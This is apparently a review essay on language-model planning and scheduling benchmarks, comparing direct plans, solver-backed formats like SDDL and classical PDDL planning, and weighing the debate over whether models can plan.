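The simple CP-SAT format also failed on all ten asynchronous tasks of Robotouille, the kitchen test that counts small steps. It cannot represent where the robot is standing or what it is holding, so the plans broke down almost immediately, as the direct plans had. PDDL2.1 can represent both, and 7 of its 40 plans worked.

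### A small language for smaller models

Sharma and Sharma (2026) tested the benefit of a narrow format more directly in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*. They designed SDDL, a scheduling language with only seven kinds of statement. A model declares the tasks and resources and adds lines such as `before("a", "b")` or `no_overlap("oven")`. A fixed program then converts these into constraints for the CP-SAT solver.

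Six models were tested on 300 SCHEDBench problems, 100 each of job-shop, single-mode project and multi-mode project scheduling. The models wrote a schedule directly, wrote a Python program that called CP-SAT, or wrote SDDL. The table shows the share of valid schedules. The first four models are small, and the last two are much larger and included for comparison.

| Model | Direct schedule | Python program | SDDL |
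|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 55.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 1.3% | 7.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.3% | 3.7% | 23.3% |
| Magistral Small 24B | 1.3% | 2.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% | not tested |

Access to a solver did little to help the small models when they had to write the code themselves. About 63% of Qwen3.5's Python programs produced no schedule, compared with 16% of its SDDL programs. With SDDL, Qwen3.5 did almost as well as the best large models.

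The ban on written working probably lowered the direct scores, but it also applied to the Python and SDDL prompts, so it can't explain why SDDL did better than Python.

Qwen3.5 improved most on job-shop problems, from 52% with direct schedules to 96% with SDDL. The valid schedules it had written directly typically took about eight times as long as the best known ones, while the typical SDDL schedule matched the best known. On single-mode projects, it reached only 17%. Sharma and Sharma examined 40 failures from the four small models and identified a cause for 36. In 19 of them, the program included all the tasks but omitted or garbled some dependencies. One program copied all 32 tasks and every duration correctly but left out two dependencies.

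This fits the earlier SCHEDBench finding that GPT-5.5's scores on project problems fell sharply when the wording varied. If the model overlooks a sentence in the problem, the solver can't detect that a rule is missing. Sharma and Sharma gave each model one attempt, and error messages might have helped the models fix some of the programs that didn't run. But a program with a missing dependency usually runs without error, so the model would need a critic that knows the correct rules to find the mistake.

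### When the task changes halfway

Zhang and colleagues also tried translation on a version of Robo Challenge in which orders, goals or equipment change two or three times during each task. Because information arrives during execution, this is no longer open-loop planning, but the system can still check each revision before using it.

In one version, the model wrote a complete new translation after every event. The average score fell from 98.8% to 46.1%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 3.6%. Direct planning averaged 23.9%.

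GPT-5-mini made a typical mistake while a potato was boiling. The mashing had to wait for the boiling, so the model listed the boiling as a dependency. But the boiling had already started, and the new translation was supposed to include only the remaining actions. The dependency therefore referred to a missing action, and the program rejected the whole translation. The model should have given the mashing an earliest start time instead.

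In the other version, the model changed only the constraints that the event affected. The program kept completed actions fixed and running actions at their original start times, and CP-SAT rescheduled the rest. The average rose to 84.5%, and all four models scored between 83.6% and 85.7%. Most of the remaining failures were among the 20 tasks that require choosing what to make before a deadline. Gemini 3 Flash's 85.7% equals the score for solving all the other tasks and none of these.

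Rewriting everything gave the models many chances to make a mistake in parts that hadn't changed. The same may be true of the Recipe2Plan critic trial, where the models had to produce a whole revised schedule each round.

### Would a solver fix the cooking schedules?

The translation results suggest that models often extract a task's rules correctly but don't apply them consistently when they write a schedule. When translating AsyncPlan-XXL tasks for CP-SAT, models listed 99% of the dependencies, but most of the plans the same models wrote directly were wrong. When planning directly, they also had to calculate the total time, and many of their answers were unreadable, so misapplied rules don't explain the whole gap.

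AsyncPlan-XXL gives the rules explicitly, whereas the models in Recipe2Plan had to guess which actions are hands-on and which depend on others. A solver would use these guesses without checking them, so it would often schedule other work during a hands-on job that GPT-4o had labelled as autonomous.

A rough calculation suggests that a solver working from GPT-4o's guesses would probably fail most tasks. GPT-4o missed about one in ten dependencies, and a two-recipe task has around two dozen. If the misses were scattered at random, only about 5 of the 65 tasks would have no missed dependencies. A missed dependency is sometimes harmless, because the solver may put the two actions in the right order anyway. But GPT-4o also mislabelled about 1.3 hands-on actions per task as autonomous.

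If the correct rules were available, the model would hardly be needed. The simple search that Wu and colleagues used for their reference plans found a valid schedule for all 65 tasks from the annotators' labels, with or without time constraints. A model that copied those labels accurately into a solver's format should do about as well. The format would need to support time constraints, which SDDL doesn't, because `before` sets only the earliest time an action can start. It would also need to allow pauses, for example by splitting ten minutes of chopping into ten one-minute pieces.

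A critic and a solver could also work together. The model would guess the rules, the solver would build a schedule from them, and a critic with the correct labels would report any clashes. To fix a clash, the model would only have to change a label, and the solver would then recalculate every start time. Wu and colleagues didn't test this combination, but the environment that checks their schedules already contains the rules such a critic would need.

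## Do these failures show that language models cannot plan?

Wu and colleagues concluded from their open-loop results that current language models "lack the planning ability to schedule multitasking without environmental feedback". This conclusion goes much further than a success rate of 3.1%. They attributed the failures to a missing ability in the models, and they generalized to every language model of the time, including those they hadn't tested. The conclusion is also part of an older debate about whether language models can plan at all, in which researchers have mostly used puzzles where only one thing happens at a time.

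### The argument that they cannot

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench*, the benchmark behind much of the early evidence. They thought that most claims about planning rested on everyday tasks, where a model might just recall a plan from its training data. So they used the kind of problems that conventional programs solve at the International Planning Competition. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks, and in Logistics it moves packages between places. The prompt describes every action and its restrictions in words and usually includes one solved example. The model then writes a complete plan, which a program checks instead of a person.

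PlanBench is therefore an open-loop test, although an easy one in some respects. In a printed example, GPT-4 has to put an orange block on a red one. It first moves the red block off a blue one, so it takes six actions instead of the four needed. The plan still passes, because the basic test accepts any valid plan. A separate test requires an optimal plan.

The benchmark also has disguised versions that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. The rules stay the same, so a conventional planner does as well as before. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and GPT-4o solved 213, both without being shown a solved example. Neither model solved any of the disguised problems.

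New names shouldn't affect a system that reasons from the rules, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were retrieving something close to plans from their training data. They also pointed out that a language model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, whereas a hard planning problem can require a very long search.

They also argued that a model could not fix its mistakes by checking its own drafts. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. It was no better at recognising a correct colouring than at producing one. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

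They also explained why so many other papers had reported success. Planning requires knowing the steps and fitting them together so that they don't interfere. A model can write a convincing wedding plan even if the steps don't fit together, because nobody will execute the text line by line. In Recipe2Plan, the recipes supply the steps, and the difficulty lies in fitting them around one cook.

The argument about computing time applies best to models that answer immediately. Kambhampati and colleagues noted that asking a model to work step by step, or training it on worked steps, changes the question. Developers have since done this on a large scale with reasoning models, which can write more when a problem is harder.

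### What newer models can do

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested seven language models on 360 new planning tasks. They first published their results in November 2025 and later added models from 2026. The tasks come from eight domains of the planning competition, including Blocksworld, delivering passengers by elevator, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The tasks are much larger than those in PlanBench, whose Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can take over a thousand steps.

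Each model received the task in the planning language PDDL, with two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt, with no tools or feedback, and a program checked its plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each one solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in place of every name.

| Planner | Kind | Ordinary names | Random strings |
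|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | conventional | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | conventional | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | conventional | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | language model | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 20 | 0 |
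| GPT-3.5 | language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner, is small, and a different choice of domains could easily have reversed it. Gemini solved more tasks in four domains and fewer in the other four. In the sandwich kitchen, it solved 44 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but in a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Still, the two are close overall, whereas GPT-3.5 solved no tasks.

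The random strings test whether models only retrieve familiar plans. Names clearly helped GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which lost 26% and 41% of their solved tasks without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, so it could still have drawn on solutions it had seen. However, it lost a net seven tasks in those domains and seven in the four it never recognised, where it should have lost more if recall were the main reason for its success.

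Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The 2024 argument about constant time per token therefore doesn't apply to it, because the model can use more tokens on a harder problem.

Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 for the elevator problem had 1,729. To write the elevator plan without feedback, a model has to track every passenger's location through hundreds of changes. So a lack of feedback alone does not prevent current models from planning, at least when the rules are complete and each action has one predictable result.

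Part of the older argument holds. Corrêa and colleagues had to check every plan because a language model can return an invalid one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed 115 tasks. The conventional planners also solved many of their tasks within seconds on a single processor, using a tiny fraction of the energy the language models used.

Some models now do well on PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system that translates tasks for a conventional planner and, for comparison, also had the models answer unaided. The table shows the unaided success rates from a 2026 revision of the paper.

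| PlanBench test | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 99.2% | 21.3% |
| Logistics | 96.8% | 49.3% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 97.0% | 33.3% |
| Disguised Logistics | 97.5% | 7.3% |

Two years earlier, the best models had solved almost none of the disguised Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.4's low scores are strange, because the much smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four tests. GPT-5.4 also came last when Sharma and Sharma tested 13 models on scheduling problems. It may have answered without a reasoning phase in both sets of tests.

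These scores are weaker evidence than the results on the 360 new tasks. PlanBench has been public since 2022, so newer models may have seen its problems in training. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer, instead of running a program that checks the rules. When they repeated the grading of GPT-5.4's plans three times, the success rate on a single test varied by 6.8 percentage points on average and by up to 12. This variation is far too small to explain the difference between the two models, but it makes small gaps between scores meaningless.

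### What a list of actions leaves out

All of these tasks are classical planning problems, in which a plan is a list of instantaneous actions performed in order. Even in domains with several trucks or robots, they move one after another. A plan therefore cannot have one agent doing two jobs at once, the mistake that invalidated many of the cooking schedules.

Corrêa and colleagues also counted any valid plan as a success. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks. This always works but can waste many moves, like doing one kitchen task at a time.

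A model that can put hundreds of steps in a valid order should have little trouble listing 26 cooking steps one after another. The strongest models could therefore probably complete nearly all the tasks in the version of Recipe2Plan without time constraints if the prompt asked only for a valid schedule, but nobody has published such a test. A fast schedule is harder than a plain sequence because earlier jobs may still be running when a new one starts.

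The PDDL files also state every rule, including what must be true before each action and what changes after it, whereas the older models had to guess some of Recipe2Plan's rules.

Corrêa and colleagues list planning with durations, planning with quantities, and finding the shortest plan among the open challenges. Their results are strong evidence that language models can plan sequences, but only indirect evidence about schedules.

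### Adding rules that the whole plan must obey

Language models do worse when a plan has to obey rules beyond those of its individual actions. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) added constraints to familiar planning problems, restricting the situations that arise during a plan. In one example, an agent in a small building has to reach a red ball, which normally takes four actions. The constraints require a green door to stay locked throughout, the agent to visit room 1 at some point, and a purple box to be in room 3 then or later. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

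A program generates constraints that make the shortest plan longer but leave each problem solvable. The models read each problem in ordinary language and had to write the shortest valid plan without feedback. The test used five environments, with 30 problems for each number of constraints. The table shows how often o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, found a shortest plan in Blocksworld.

| Constraints | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
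|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest plan found | 76% | 30% | 26% | 10% | 0% |

With 30 problems per column, chance can't explain a fall from 76% to zero. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also got worse as the number of constraints grew. Requiring the shortest plan lowers these scores, but it doesn't fully explain the failures. With ten constraints, most models failed to write a valid plan of any length for most problems.

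Some of the mistakes resemble those in the kitchen tests. In the example with the red ball, o3 tried to pick up the box without facing it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to put the box down where there was a door, and DeepSeek-R1 ignored the constraint about room 3. Mantenoglou and colleagues attribute such errors to models losing track of the current situation, imagining situations that don't exist, or misreading constraints.

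They also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It set itself subgoals, tried alternatives, went back when it found a better route, and rechecked its actions against the constraints, so it was doing much more than retrieving a plan. But unlike a systematic search, it didn't keep several possible plans open at once. It found one valid plan and then tried to shorten it, which doesn't reliably produce the shortest plan. A scheduler that worked this way might find a valid schedule and then make it invalid while trying to save time. GPT-4o and o1-mini did something similar when Wu and colleagues asked them to speed up valid cooking schedules.

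These constraints cover only the order of events, not the time between them. A rule such as "pour the butter within two minutes of melting it" needs a clock, which the test doesn't have. Plans in this test also get longer as constraints are added, so the results can't separate the effect of the constraints from the effect of length. But GPT-5 managed plans of hundreds of steps in the competition domains, so length alone is unlikely to explain why it struggled.

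### Do such tests measure planning or typing?

A model can fail a planning test because the answer is too long, the question has no solution, or the prompt asks for something the checker doesn't need. Researchers argued about all three in 2025, after *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on large puzzles.

The Apple team used four puzzles, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk cannot sit on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers could make the solution as long as they liked by adding disks. They ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size.

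Every reasoning model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Close to the collapse they also wrote less reasoning, although most were well under their token limit. Giving the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues saw these results as a sign of fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but acknowledged that puzzles cover only a narrow part of it.

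In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the collapse came mostly from the design of the test. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a list for 13 disks would need over 80,000, more than the models' limit of 64,000. River Crossing, another puzzle, has no solution with six or more pairs of people, yet models scored zero for not finding one. The Blocksworld prompt asked for the fewest moves, but the checker accepted any valid list.

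Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all of the answers were right. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, but the bigger problem is that the Hanoi program is a standard programming exercise, so a model can write it from memory. The result shows that the models knew the method, which the Apple team's own experiment with the method in the prompt already suggested. The two sides agree that the models failed to write out a long solution correctly, but not on whether that counts as a failure of reasoning.

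Output limits can't explain the whole collapse either. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,500 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit. He suggests that they cut their answers short, and cites a model that broke off a list to avoid making it too long. That may account for some failures, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, so neither length nor impossibility explains the failure.

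Later models have settled part of the dispute by showing that the 2025 collapse was a limit of the models of that time, not a permanent barrier. The 1,729-step elevator plan is longer than the 1,023-move solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini alone solved about 73% of their Hanoi puzzles, even though the prompt required the shortest solution.

The objections apply to Recipe2Plan to very different degrees.

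| Objection to the puzzle tests | Does it apply to the open-loop cooking test? |
|---|---|
| The answer doesn't fit in the output limit | No. The list takes five or six hundred tokens out of 2,048. |
| The limit leaves no room to work out the answer | Yes, for the older models. There was little space to check a draft and start again. |
| Some problems have no solution | No. The reference search found a valid schedule for all 65 tasks. |
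| The prompt asks for more than the checker requires | Yes. It asks for speed, but any valid schedule counts as a success. |
| A different answer format would give better results | Probably. Models did much better on other scheduling tests when they listed the rules and a solver chose the times. |
| A small error rate ruins a long answer | Yes. A single invalid action fails the whole task. |

The most important point is that the prompt asked for fast schedules, while the checker also accepted slow ones when there were no time constraints. In those cases, GPT-4o failed by attempting fast schedules when slow ones would have passed. These are still failures, since a cook who asks for a quick dinner doesn't want an impossible timetable. But they may have more to do with choosing overly ambitious plans than with being unable to plan.

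Defending models by pointing to the answer format also has a drawback. If a model can give a solver the right rules but can't write a valid schedule itself, it has described the task correctly and the solver has done the planning. This ability is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can plan.

### Does the conclusion from Recipe2Plan hold?

The eight models in the original test almost never wrote a valid schedule when asked for a fast one under the test's prompt and output limit.

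The claim that the models "lack the planning ability" goes further than these failures justify. The models also had to guess the unwritten rules, keep to a short answer and balance speed against validity, and the test can't separate the effects of these demands from planning ability. With feedback, GPT-4o completed most of the same tasks. Feedback let it repair its choices, but it still had to order about 26 actions and fit them around each other, which takes at least some planning.

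The sentence was too broad as a general statement about language models, even in March 2025. Reasoning models already existed, and Wu and colleagues had used one of them, o1-mini, to repair failed plans in the same paper, but they didn't include it in the open-loop test. They kept the sentence in an appendix of the published version that November, although they also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed about 60% of the tasks without feedback. Gemini had the correct rules in its prompt but still had to work out a schedule.

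Other tests also contradict the claim that language models cannot plan. GPT-5 did well on Jain and Wetter's scheduling problems with shared resources, and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Sharma and Sharma's job-shop problems. Neither model received feedback, and the tasks involved overlapping actions with durations, which the classical planning tests leave out.

A few successes refute the claim that language models cannot plan, but they don't show that a model plans reliably, and GPT-5 still failed most of the cooking tasks. Corrêa and colleagues write that the question "is settling". That seems right for sequences of actions with complete rules. For schedules in which one cook must finish quickly, the answer still depends on the model, how much text it may write, and whether it is told which jobs need the cook's hands.
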